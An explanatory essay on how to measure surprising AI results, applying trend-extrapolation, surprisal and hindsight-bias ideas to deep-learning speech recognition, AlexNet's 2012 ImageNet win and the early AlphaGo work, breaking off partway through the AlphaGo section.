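# The 2012 deep learning breakthrough compared with AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 as AI surprises

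## How the size of an AI surprise can be measured

Four results often appear in accounts of how artificial intelligence (AI) exceeded expectations: AlexNet in 2012, AlphaGo in 2016, and GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 in 2020.

AlexNet, a program for labelling photographs, won the yearly ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. It got about one image in six wrong, while every rival got at least one in four wrong. AlexNet was a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers. The "deep" in deep learning refers to the many layers in such a network.

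DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, built AlphaGo to play the board game Go. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one.

GPT-3 is a language model from OpenAI, a neural network that learned to predict the next word from an enormous amount of text. It caught people's attention with few-shot learning, in which a user puts a few worked examples in the prompt and the model attempts a task that nobody had trained it for.

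AlphaFold 2, also from DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. In the 2020 round of CASP, a blind contest held every two years, its predictions came close to the shapes found in the laboratory for most of the proteins.

People group these four results because they share roughly the same recipe (a large neural network, a lot of data and a lot of computing power) and because each is usually said to have arrived earlier than expected. Whether it did depends on how surprise is measured. A surprise can be a score far above the trend in earlier scores, an event that people had thought unlikely, or a result that led many people to change what they were working on. A result can be surprising in one of these senses but not the others. One that is on trend can still astonish everyone who wasn't following the trend, and a big jump on a measure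 nobody cares about will draw no comment.

### Years ahead of trend

The most developed method for the first of these comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group revised substantially in 2020, expresses the size of a jump as the number of years by which it came early:

$$\text{years ahead} = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{last value}}{\text{past progress per year}} - \text{years elapsed}$$

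AI Impacts uses the word "discontinuity" for progress far above what extrapolation predicts. It counts jumps that put a technology more than ten years ahead of trend, and calls those over a hundred years "large". In its example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year, and a new development now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken a hundred years at the old rate but took five, so the development is 95 years ahead of trend. Because the elapsed years are subtracted, a technology that stalls for a century and then makes up all the lost ground at once scores zero.

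Nearly all the difficulty is in estimating the denominator, the past rate of progress. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a researcher picks a period that seems to form one trend, judges whether it looks linear or exponential, and takes the average rate between its first and last points. For an exponential trend, the same formula applies to the logarithms of the values. In the example above, if the 2 units a year had been steady percentage growth (a third of one percent at 600 units), the answer would be about 81 years instead of 95. The choice of trend makes a small difference there, but it can make a huge one. The *Great Eastern*, a gigantic steamship of 1858, was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But naval ships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards a vertical line,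 and against that curve the lead shrinks to 11 or 13 years.

AI results raise the problem in a particular form, because so many AI scores are error rates. A blogger writing as srconstantin, in *more on progress in image recognition* (2017), first judged that image recognition was slowing down, since accuracy was rising by less each year, and then took it back. Accuracy can't pass 100%, so the raw percentage has to flatten out however well the programs are doing. The logarithm of the error rate has no such ceiling. Neither does the reciprocal, one divided by the error rate. Take an invented contest in which the best error rate is 40% in the first year, 36% in the second and 18% in the third:

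| Plot of the error rate | Progress in year two | Progress in year three | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw percentage | 4 points | 18 points | 3.5 |
| Logarithm (base 2) | 0.15 | 1.00 | 5.6 |
| Reciprocal | 0.28 | 2.78 | 9.0 |

The same three invented data points give a lead of anywhere from three and a half to nine years, depending on whether the error rate is plotted directly, as a logarithm or as a reciprocal. Real data show a similar spread. *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, by AI Impacts, puts AlexNet three, four or six years ahead on the same three plots. AI Impacts thinks the logarithm and the reciprocal are more plausible than the raw rate, because cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% is surely easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. That seems right, but it gives no reason to prefer the logarithm to the reciprocal, or the reverse.

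The invented contest has another weakness, which is that its past trend consists of one step. Move the second year's result from 36% to 38%, a difference that could come down to which teams happened to enter, and the lead on the raw percentage goes from 3.5 years to 9. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, put this sort of sensitivity on a proper footing. They took cost records for 53 technologies, went back to past dates, pretended not to know what came next, and extrapolated. In their basic model the logarithm of the cost moves each year by a steady amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. A forecaster who has seen $m$ yearly steps and looks $\tau$ years ahead should then expect a squared error of about

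$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

where $K$ is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term comes from shocks that haven't happened yet, and the second from having misjudged the steady rate. Five years out, a forecaster with one past step has a typical error more than twice that of a forecaster with twenty. And with only one step there is no way to estimate $K$ at all, because nothing in the record separates the steady rate from the noise. ImageNet had run twice before AlexNet, so its record held exactly one step. A figure of "four years ahead" from such a record comes with no error bar, and nobody can supply one.

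AI Impacts scores a data point only if there are at least two earlier ones. It calls a jump "robust" only if, in a researcher's opinion, the earlier trend was clear enough that no sensible continuation of it would have reached the new value. It also leaves out measures that start from zero. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of the first scooter off a production line, which is infinitely far ahead of the previous trend in scooters. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the breadth of human ability.) The exclusion is sensible, but it means that the method cannot measure a jump in an ability that nobody had scored before.

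The size of a surprise also depends on what is measured. Nuclear weapons were about seven thousand years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts could not establish that they were any improvement in energy per dollar.

### What people expected

Expectation needs a different unit. If someone gave an event a probability $p$ and it then happened, its surprisal is

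$$-\log_2 p$$

in bits. An event at even odds carries one bit when it occurs, and an event at one in eight carries three. Surprisal belongs to a person and a date as much as to an event: if one Go player thought a computer victory had a one-in-eight chance this year and another thought it even money, the same match brought the first of them three bits and the second one.

Surprisal is only one way to measure surprise. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) collects 18 mathematical definitions from neuroscience and psychology and sorts them into four groups. One group measures how badly a prediction missed, another the chance that the world has changed, and a third how far an observation moved someone's beliefs. The fourth adjusts for how confident the person was. The difference between a miss and a change of belief matters most here, because an improbable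 event need not teach anybody anything, a limitation that *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) also stresses. Any particular draw in a lottery with 14 million combinations carries nearly 24 bits of surprisal, but it doesn't change anyone's view of lotteries. A computer's win at Go might carry only three bits and still greatly change a researcher's view of how fast the field is moving.

A measure of surprise should specify whose probability it uses: that of insiders on the team that produced the result, other experts in the field, or outside observers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, makes a similar distinction in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017). He argues that progress depends on what the best-informed people know, while most forecasts come from people with average knowledge, who judge by how hard the problem feels to them. Even the best-informed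 can be badly wrong. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran the first one. By his 1939 estimate, his own success carried 3.3 bits of surprise. But three months before the experiment, Fermi knew how to do it. If he put the probability of success at 95% by then, less than a tenth of a bit remained for him, while a physicist outside the project still had all of the surprise ahead. Yudkowsky picked these cases to make his point, so they don't show how often insiders misjudge their own work. They do show that whether experts saw a result coming depends on which experts are meant, and at what time.

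The obvious way to measure a surprise is to ask people how likely they thought the outcome was, but they are usually asked afterwards, when knowing the outcome can distort their answers. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the classic experiments. Students read a short account of an unfamiliar episode, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814, and gave probabilities for four possible outcomes. Some were first told that a particular outcome had occurred, which was often false. In all 24 comparisons, people who had been told that an outcome happened rated it more likely than people who hadn't, by 10.8 percentage points on average, and the effect on the odds was greatest for the outcomes that had looked least likely. In a further experiment, students told to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome still overestimated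 what they would have known.

Hearing an outcome roughly doubled the odds that Fischhoff's students gave it. If AI researchers behave the same way, a researcher who would have said 10% beforehand will say about 18% afterwards, which lowers the surprisal from 3.3 bits to 2.5.

They may not behave the same way. The subjects were students with no stake in the Gurkas, and attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. A related finding, closer to the case of AI, is that people who have seen the result of a scientific experiment find it less surprising than people who must imagine it. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, this held up in a 2021 replication with 608 participants. Motive can have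 the opposite effect, since a team that has just won something has reason to recall that nobody thought it possible. Recollections may therefore understate or overstate the surprise, and it is hard to know how much to correct them.

A registered forecast avoids these problems because someone wrote it down, with a probability or a date, before the outcome was known. The economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt set up a platform to collect such forecasts for social science. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* quotes their reason, which is that people routinely judge how novel a finding is, but only after they know it.

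Forecasts made in advance also have faults, since they can depend on how the question is framed. Yudkowsky cites a survey in which machine-learning researchers' combined forecast did not reach even odds on the full automation of every occupation until 121 years ahead. A random subset was asked instead about machines beating humans at every task, and their combined forecast reached even odds at 44 years. Often there is no forecast at all. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, who had been agreeing that human-level AI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were sure could not be done within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. Surprisal can't be calculated where nobody held a definite expectation, because the calculation requires a probability $p$.

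### The speed of the reaction

Reaction has no formula of this kind. The evidence is mostly the dates when rival groups took up the method, money and staff moved, and newspapers and governments noticed. These dates are a poor substitute for the other two measures. A fast response may mean that the method was easy to copy. Slow responses are also hard to interpret. Yudkowsky describes a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which a room filled with smoke while students completed a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. If research fields work at all like that, a slow response may only mean that everyone was waiting for someone else to move.

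### How often technology jumps

The size of a jump in years means little unless we know how common such jumps are. AI Impacts gathered around ninety suggestions of abrupt progress, some by offering a bounty and some by searching for graphs with sudden rises. It ended up with 38 trends that had usable data, from bridge spans to book production. Twenty of the 38 contained at least one jump of more than ten years. Ten events produced a robust jump of more than a century, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable.

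Those figures are high because the group went looking for jumps. It warns that the results may serve as "a loose upper bound" on how often similar trends jump, and it expects the data to contain many minor errors. It also followed some trends for only a short period, so it may have missed a few jumps. Even in this hand-picked set, eighteen trends had no ten-year jump, and on average only 1.4% of new data points were robust jumps of a century or more.

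The number of jumps varied greatly with the kind of measure. Sixteen trends tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and averaged 4.6 jumps each, while six tracked something close to the product's purpose and averaged 0.3. Six trends is a small sample, but a contest score that rival teams are all trying to raise seems closer to the second kind of measure, which is a reason to expect AI benchmarks to improve more smoothly than ship size.

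Computer chess fits that expectation. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against one another on standard hardware, using Elo, a scale on which a given gap in rating corresponds to a given expected score. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump of ten years in the best program's rating between 1984 and 2018. The largest departure, four years in 2008, is conspicuous only because the rest of the curve is so regular, and part of it came from the association moving some programs to faster machines just as a strong new one, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. (Another AI Impacts page puts what is apparently the same jump in 2007, at a bit over five years, which gives some idea of the method's precision.)

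IBM's Deep Blue caused a famous shock in 1997 by beating the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, but the jump does not appear on this curve. This is partly because the rating list covered programs on standard hardware, which excluded a purpose-built machine like Deep Blue. The curve shows that ordinary chess programs made no leap around the time of the match, but it can't show how far ahead of trend Deep Blue was.

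## 2009 to 2013: speech recognition and ImageNet

In 2011, a program that could name the objects in a photograph got most of its skill from its designers. It first described thousands of small patches of the picture using a fixed procedure. The best known of these procedures, SIFT, records which way the edges run in each patch. The program then condensed the descriptions into one long list of numbers for the whole picture, often using a method called the Fisher vector. It used the labels on the training photographs only in the last stage, when a fairly simple classifier learned which lists of numbers went with which labels. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' account of the contest, describes the 2010 and 2011 winners as working roughly this way.

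A deep network takes in raw pixels, and each layer computes patterns from the output of the layer below. Training adjusts all the layers together until the network produces the right label, so nobody has to decide that edges matter or how to describe them.

Speech recognition had a similar arrangement. A hidden Markov model kept track of the order and timing of the sounds in a sentence, and another part of the program scored how well each short slice of the recording matched each possible sound. For decades that second part was a Gaussian mixture model, which describes a sound as a sum of bell curves. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), an overview by groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, explains why mixtures waste data. A mixture assumes that a single bell curve produced each slice, so each of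 its parameters is estimated from only a small fraction of the recordings. In a deep network, many units can respond to the same slice. The network can also take in several neighbouring slices at once (eleven, in some of these systems), which mixtures do badly. The groups replaced the mixture model with a deep network and kept the hidden Markov model.

### What researchers expected before 2012

Most of the evidence on the mood before 2012 is recollection, much of it from people who turned out to be right. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of the AlexNet paper, has a new prologue that recalls the leading vision conference rejecting a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for reading handwriting. The conference rejected it on the grounds that it used a neural network and so gave no insight into how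 to design a vision system. The prologue also recalls that most vision researchers thought a program would never learn to classify objects in ordinary photographs from examples and labels alone. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* gives a milder recollection, of a 2008 AI course at Princeton that left the writer with the impression that neural networks had become a backwater.

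Fei-Fei Li, who led the building of ImageNet, faced a different doubt, about data. Understanding AI quotes a mentor telling her she had taken the idea "way too far". Deep Dojo's *The Story Behind ImageNet* reports her recollection that a big computer vision conference gave the dataset only a poster in 2009, and that her team handed out ImageNet pens to attract interest.

The rival entries in the 2012 contest are better evidence, because the teams described their methods at the time, and the descriptions are still on ImageNet's results page. Oxford's team described "a conventional pipeline" of Fisher vectors and linear classifiers. A joint team from the French institute INRIA and Xerox, which had won in 2011, reported an improvement of about 2% over the previous year's way of training. All five of AlexNet's rivals built on Fisher vectors, and none used a deep network. These experienced groups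 evidently thought that refining the existing method was their best option, and that a good year's work would improve results by a couple of percent.

Hinton and colleagues note that neural networks with a single hidden layer (one layer between input and output) had achieved some success in speech recognition two decades earlier, but not enough to compete seriously with Gaussian mixtures. Given that record, it was reasonable to expect the next neural network to disappoint as well.

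### Speech, 2009 to 2012

The first signs of the breakthrough came in speech recognition. In 2009 Li Deng of Microsoft began working with Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto on networks with many layers, according to BigDATAwire's *Deep Neural Networks Power Big Gains in Speech Recognition* (2014). Deng recalls in the article that people at the time didn't realise how important the number of layers was becoming.

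The early results of deep networks in speech recognition were unconvincing. Researchers first tested them on TIMIT, a small collection of recorded sentences in which a program has to identify the individual speech sounds. A deep network eventually got 20.7% of the sounds wrong, only slightly better than the 21.7% for the best Gaussian mixtures, which were improving at about the same time. Gains on TIMIT also had a reputation for disappearing on harder tasks.

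This time they didn't vanish. Hinton and colleagues collect results from five large tasks, in which the programs had to transcribe whole sentences from a big vocabulary:

| Task | Hours of training speech | Error, Gaussian mixtures | Error, deep network | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard (phone calls) | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |
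| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

(The Bing figures count whole sentences with any mistake in them, and the others count words. Google's mixtures had more training speech than its network did.)

*Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) presented the Switchboard result in August 2011, a year before AlexNet. AlexNet's error was about 36% below the previous year's best, a proportional improvement similar to Switchboard's. The Switchboard result therefore counts as a precursor, meaning an earlier and weaker result from a similar method that a careful observer could have read as a warning. Hinton was not an author of the Switchboard paper, but he had earlier worked with Microsoft on deep networks for speech.

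Microsoft's own accounts of its success differ on how far ahead of trend the gain in speech recognition was. Slides from Microsoft (2013) describe more than ten years with no improvement, followed by a fall in error from about 23% to under 15%. If so, the lead is infinite when measured in years of past progress, because the earlier rate of progress was zero. Rashid, the company's research chief, gave a more measured account in a November 2012 post, *Microsoft Research shows a promising new breakthrough in speech translation technology*. He wrote that speech systems had been improving for thirty years and called the new gain the most dramatic change in accuracy since 1979.

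A bigger problem with the infinite lead is that the 27.4% in the table is the error of Gaussian mixtures trained on the same 309 hours as the network. Another mixture system, trained on 2,000 hours, had an error of 18.6%. It adapted to each speaker, passed over each recording several times and combined several guesses. The deep network reached 18.5% in one pass, with less than a sixth of the data. That was a large gain in efficiency, but it lowered the best score on this test by only 0.1 points. On a second Switchboard test, the best score improved by one point. Fewer people noticed speech probably in part because these improvements were small, and because the network was one component of a larger system.

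Vision had its own precursor in 2011, when a Swiss group's network identified German traffic signs correctly 99.46% of the time, compared with 99.22% for the best of 32 human participants. Markoff (2012) reports these figures in the *New York Times* story *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs*. But traffic signs are flat, standardised and designed to be easy to tell apart, so a vision researcher could reasonably doubt that the method would work on a photograph of a leopard in long grass.

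### What AlexNet was

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered the 2012 contest under the team name SuperVision. Their network had eight trainable layers. The first five were convolutional: each slid the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture, so the network didn't have to learn separately what an ear looks like in each part of it. The last three connected every unit to every unit in the layer before, and the final layer produced a probability for each of 1,000 labels. The team trained the network's 60 million adjustable numbers on about 1.2 million labelled photographs.

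The team trained the network for five or six days on two graphics cards of the kind sold for video games. Each card had three gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so the team put half the units on each and connected the two halves only at certain layers.

Several choices made this feasible. The units used the function $\max(0, x)$ instead of the older S-shaped curve, which took six times as many training steps to reach the same accuracy in a smaller test. To stop the network from memorising its examples, the team trained it on random crops and mirror images of the photographs. They also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in a layer for each training example, so that no unit can depend on particular others.

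Little of this was new. LeCun's group had used convolutional networks for handwritten digits by 1990, others had tried $\max(0, x)$, and Hinton's group had published dropout a few months before. The measurements in the paper suggest that no single technique explains the win. On the 2010 test, Krizhevsky and colleagues credit the larger two-card network with cutting the error by 1.2 points, a way of normalising the units' output with 1.2, overlapping summaries of neighbouring units with 0.3, and averaging over ten crops of each test picture with 1.3. These sum to 4.0 points, which overstates their combined effect because such gains overlap, while the lead over the best earlier method on that test was 8.7 points. They give no figure for dropout or for the random crops in training, but say that the network overfitted badly without either one.

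The rest presumably came from scale, meaning a large network and enough data to train it. This looks partly like an effort jump, a sudden rise in the money, staff, computing power or data that goes into a problem. PASCAL VOC, the earlier contest on which the organisers modelled ImageNet, had about 20,000 images in 2010, while ImageNet had over 1.4 million. In their 2017 epilogue, Krizhevsky and colleagues call Li's dataset the essential missing ingredient. Li and Krishna (2022) take a similar view in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, describing ImageNet as a breakthrough from which the new algorithms followed. The data explains why the result didn't come in 2005, but not why only one team had it in 2012, since AlexNet's rivals had the same photographs and got much less out of them.

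### The scores

The contest measured top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label is not among a program's five best guesses. A photograph often shows several things but carries only one label, so ImageNet allowed five guesses to avoid penalising a program for naming something else in the picture.

Sources give three error rates for AlexNet. A single network had an error of 18.2%, and averaging the predictions of five such networks reduced this to 16.4%. The team reached 15.3% by adding two more networks, which they had first trained on all 15 million images in the wider ImageNet collection and then tuned to the contest. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had an error of 26.2%. It averaged several classifiers and used only the contest's images, so 16.4% is the fair comparison and the gap is 9.8 points. The next two teams had errors of 27.0% and 27.1%.

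AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports a median accuracy of 81%, or an error of 19%, for five people who tried the task without training. AlexNet was the first contest entry with a lower error, although the five were the researchers and a few of their friends, which is a weak sample. A person who had studied the categories had an error of 5.1%.

### How many years ahead

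Russakovsky and colleagues give the best errors as 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012. On the raw error rate, the field had improved by 2.4 points in a year and AlexNet improved it by 9.4 in the next:

$$\frac{25.8 - 16.4}{28.2 - 25.8} - 1 = \frac{9.4}{2.4} - 1 \approx 2.9 \text{ years}$$

On the logarithm of the error rate:

$$\frac{\log_2(25.8/16.4)}{\log_2(28.2/25.8)} - 1 = \frac{0.654}{0.128} - 1 \approx 4.1 \text{ years}$$

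And on the reciprocal:

$$\frac{1/0.164 - 1/0.258}{1/0.258 - 1/0.282} - 1 = \frac{2.22}{0.33} - 1 \approx 5.7 \text{ years}$$

AI Impacts reports these as three, four and six years, all below its ten-year threshold for a discontinuity. Using the 15.3% figure would make them 3.4, 4.9 and 7.1 years.

The main problem is that the 2.4 points in the denominator depend on which teams entered. If NEC, the 2010 winner, had not entered that year, the best error rate would have been Xerox's 33.6%. The improvement by 2011 would then have been 7.8 points, putting AlexNet 0.2, 0.7 or 1.5 years ahead. If Xerox had instead not entered in 2011, the best error rate that year would have been Amsterdam's 31.0%, which is worse than the 2010 result, and the formula would have had no improvement to divide by.

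The test also changed from year to year, with the organisers replacing 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012. The 2010 test allows a cleaner comparison. The lowest error rates on it were 28.2% in 2010, 25.7% in work published in 2011, and 17.0% for a single AlexNet network. These figures give leads of 2.5, 3.5 and 4.8 years.

One could also argue for a much bigger number. Tokyo's 26.2% in 2012 was slightly worse than Xerox's winning 25.8% in 2011, so hand-designed features had apparently stopped improving. Between 2010 and 2012, their error rate fell by an average of one point a year. At that rate they would have needed about 10 years from 2012 to reach AlexNet's score, or 13 on the logarithmic scale and 17 on the reciprocal scale. These figures estimate how long the old method would have taken to catch up, which is a slightly different question, and they depend heavily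 on one bad year, when the new categories may simply have been harder. But people may well have this question in mind when they call AlexNet a leap.

The contests that followed are more informative than any of these figures:

| Year | Best top-5 error | Improvement in points | Improvement in log base 2 | Improvement in reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | | | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
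| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 0.65 | 2.22 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 0.49 | 2.45 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 0.80 | 6.38 |

On the raw scale, 2012 stands out as a jump. On the logarithmic scale it is the first of three large steps, and on the reciprocal scale it is the smallest of the three. The latter two scales make more sense for error rates, and on them AlexNet looks more like the start of a faster trend than a one-off leap. The years-ahead measure misses this because it compares a result only with earlier progress. A forecaster in late 2012 who treated AlexNet as a lucky outlier and expected progress to return to its old rate would have been badly wrong within a year.

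### What the insiders expected

No forecast of the contest by Krizhevsky, Sutskever or Hinton seems to survive, but their test scores are nearly as good a guide to what they expected. The organisers had released the answers to the 2010 test, so the team could grade itself at will, and it did most of its experiments there. An abstract of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that is still on the conference's website reports an error rate of 18.9% on that test, from a network of 500,000 units. The final version reports 17.0% and 650,000 units, so the abstract presumably dates from an earlier stage. Even then, the team's error rate was almost seven points lower than any published result. On the 2012 practice images, for which the team also had the labels, five averaged networks had an error rate of 16.4%, the same as the team's later result in the contest.

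So the winning team was unsure only about what its rivals had, and a rival could have won only with a breakthrough of its own. If the team put its chance of winning at 95%, the result was less than a tenth of a bit of surprise. For a vision researcher who gave neural networks one chance in fifty, it was 5.6 bits. These probabilities are invented, but the actual difference between the groups must have been similar.

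The AlexNet team also predicted in its 2012 paper that its results would improve with nothing more than faster graphics cards and bigger datasets. In November 2012 Hinton told Markoff that the approach "scales beautifully" and that there was no looking back. That month the speech groups, Hinton among them, wrote that they expected the gap between deep networks and Gaussian mixtures to keep growing. None of these forecasts included a number, but their direction was right for ImageNet. They were less reliable on the details. The AlexNet team expected preliminary training without labels to help, though the speech groups had found that it improved results on Switchboard by less than a point.

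Hinton's confidence should still be discounted somewhat. According to the 2017 prologue itself, the neural networks of the 1980s did not meet their advocates' very high expectations. Someone who expects success for decades will be right when it comes, even if they can't predict the year. The 18.9% figure is better evidence than decades of faith that the insiders knew in 2012.

### How others reacted

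LeCun told Markoff in the same month that jumps in accuracy like these were "very rare indeed". But he had worked on such networks for decades, so his reaction doesn't show how surprised his opponents were. Anthony Goldbloom had less of a stake. His company, Kaggle, had just run a contest for the drug maker Merck to predict which molecules might make useful drugs, and Hinton's students won it after entering at the last minute. Goldbloom called the result "breathtaking" because nobody would have expected deep learning to win on that dataset.

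Li was on maternity leave when the ImageNet results came in, according to Coinlive's *2012 180 days that changed the destiny of mankind*, a much later retelling. The closest source for her view at the time is the organisers' 2014 paper, which she co-wrote and which calls 2012 a turning point. Other vision researchers' actions after the results are a better guide to their views than their later recollections of what they said. Jitendra Malik, one of the field's senior figures, was on a Berkeley team that entered the 2014 contest with a method based on convolutional networks. Oxford, the champion of the "conventional pipeline" in 2012, won part of the 2014 contest with networks of up to 19 layers.

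The main dates run as follows:

- **Summer 2012:** LeCun, Hinton and Andrew Ng of Stanford organise a summer school on deep learning at a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, as IPAM's *LeCun Cited in NYT Article on Machine Learning* (2012) records. Interest was growing before the contest.
- **October 2012:** The ImageNet organisers hold their workshop at the European Conference on Computer Vision in Florence. On 25 October, Rashid gives a talk in Tianjin while a program transcribes it, translates it and speaks it in Chinese in a version of his own voice.
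- **23 November 2012:** Markoff's story appears online, and then on the front page of the *New York Times*.
- **December 2012:** Companies bid for Hinton and his two students at an auction in Lake Tahoe, where they are presenting the AlexNet paper. Google wins at $44 million, according to Coinlive.
- **2013:** The contest draws 24 teams, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined. The vast majority use deep convolutional networks.
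- **2014:** The number of teams rises to 36, and almost all of them use such networks.

Markoff was well informed, but his front-page story on the deep learning breakthrough, published six weeks after the workshop, does not mention AlexNet's win. It covers the Merck contest, traffic signs, Google's image work and Microsoft's speech demonstration. The wider public heard about a run of results in several fields at the time, and ImageNet came to be seen as the decisive moment only later.

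Vision researchers responded quickly. Of the 18 teams that entered the image-labelling part of the 2013 contest, nine had a lower error than AlexNet's 16.4%. Amsterdam's error fell from 29.6% to 14.3% in a year, and Oxford's from 27.0% to 15.2%. It helped that Krizhevsky had put his graphics-card code online, and that the hardware was two cards anyone could buy. The Tokyo group that had come second in 2012 was slower to improve. Its error was still 24.4% in 2013, and reached 18.3% only in 2014.

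## 2014 to 2017: AlphaGo

In December 2014, two groups published results from training networks like AlexNet to play Go. One paper, *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014), cited the ImageNet results as a reason to try this. If such networks could recognize patterns in photographs, they might also recognize them on a Go board, which is also a grid containing shapes. The paper's four authors, who included Ilya Sutskever of the AlexNet team, all later worked on AlphaGo.

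Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, so a "stone" is also a unit of skill. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu, for beginners, up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan to 7 dan, with neighbouring ranks about one stone apart. Professionals have a separate dan scale that goes up to 9, and its ranks are much closer together.

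### Why Go was hard

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives chess about 35 legal moves per position and about 80 moves per game. It gives Go about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game. That makes roughly $10^{123}$ possible move sequences in chess and $10^{360}$ in Go.

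The size of Go's tree was only part of the difficulty, because chess's $10^{123}$ sequences are also too many to search. A chess program looks some moves ahead, stops, and scores the position it has reached, largely by counting pieces. In Go all the stones are alike, and the value of a group may depend on a fight that will not be settled for another fifty moves. No one had managed to write a good scoring rule, and many researchers had concluded that a program could not learn one, as Maddison and colleagues recall.

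The best programs before AlphaGo avoided the problem with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that Rémi Coulom and others introduced in 2006. To judge a position, the program runs many "rollouts", in which it plays the game to the end with fast, largely random moves, and counts how often each side wins. It keeps a tree of the positions it has examined. On each pass it follows a path down the tree, choosing moves that have won often but giving a bonus to those it has rarely tried. It then adds a new position at the bottom, runs a rollout from there, and updates the win counts of every move along the path. After thousands of passes, most of the rollouts have gone to the promising moves, and the program plays the one it has tried most often.

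Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, also used patterns from expert games to guide its search. By 2015 it had reached 6 dan, a strong amateur rank, on the online Go server KGS.

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that Go programs had improved fairly steadily for three decades, by about one stone a year, and that faster hardware could account for around half of the improvement. For strong amateurs, a stone is worth about 200 Elo points, an advantage that should win about three games in four. Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, notes that the best KGS ranks improved more slowly in the years before AlphaGo.

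### The neural-network programs of 2014 and 2015

Both groups trained their networks to guess the next move in games between strong players. Earlier programs had guessed 35% to 39% of moves correctly. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, reached 44.4%, and Maddison and colleagues reached 55%. A member of Maddison's team, a 6-dan amateur, scored 52% on a sample of the same positions.

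Deeper, larger networks played much better. A small three-layer network beat GnuGo, an older program, in 3% of games, while the twelve-layer network beat it in 97% without search. The large network showed almost no sign of memorising its training examples, which Maddison and colleagues took to mean that a bigger one would do better. When they added Monte Carlo search to the network, it beat the network alone in 87% of games.

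The large improvement in move prediction came in December 2014, and AlphaGo's 57.0% accuracy was only slightly higher. People who followed only the rankings of playing strength still had no reason to expect a breakthrough. The 2014 network won only 11% of games against Pachi, an open-source search program, when Pachi had plenty of time, and Pachi was much weaker than Crazy Stone.

That changed late in 2015. Brundage describes a program, built around a neural network by one or two Facebook researchers, that climbed two or three dan in a few months to a solid 5 dan. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen, Crazy Stone's main rival, briefly reached 7 dan, reportedly also with the help of neural networks. By then AlphaGo had already beaten a professional, but DeepMind had not yet announced it.

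### What AlphaGo added

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two kinds of network. A policy network proposes moves, so the search can ignore most of the 250 options. A value network estimates who will win from a position, which gives the program the scoring rule that earlier Go programs had lacked. Silver and colleagues built the networks in stages.

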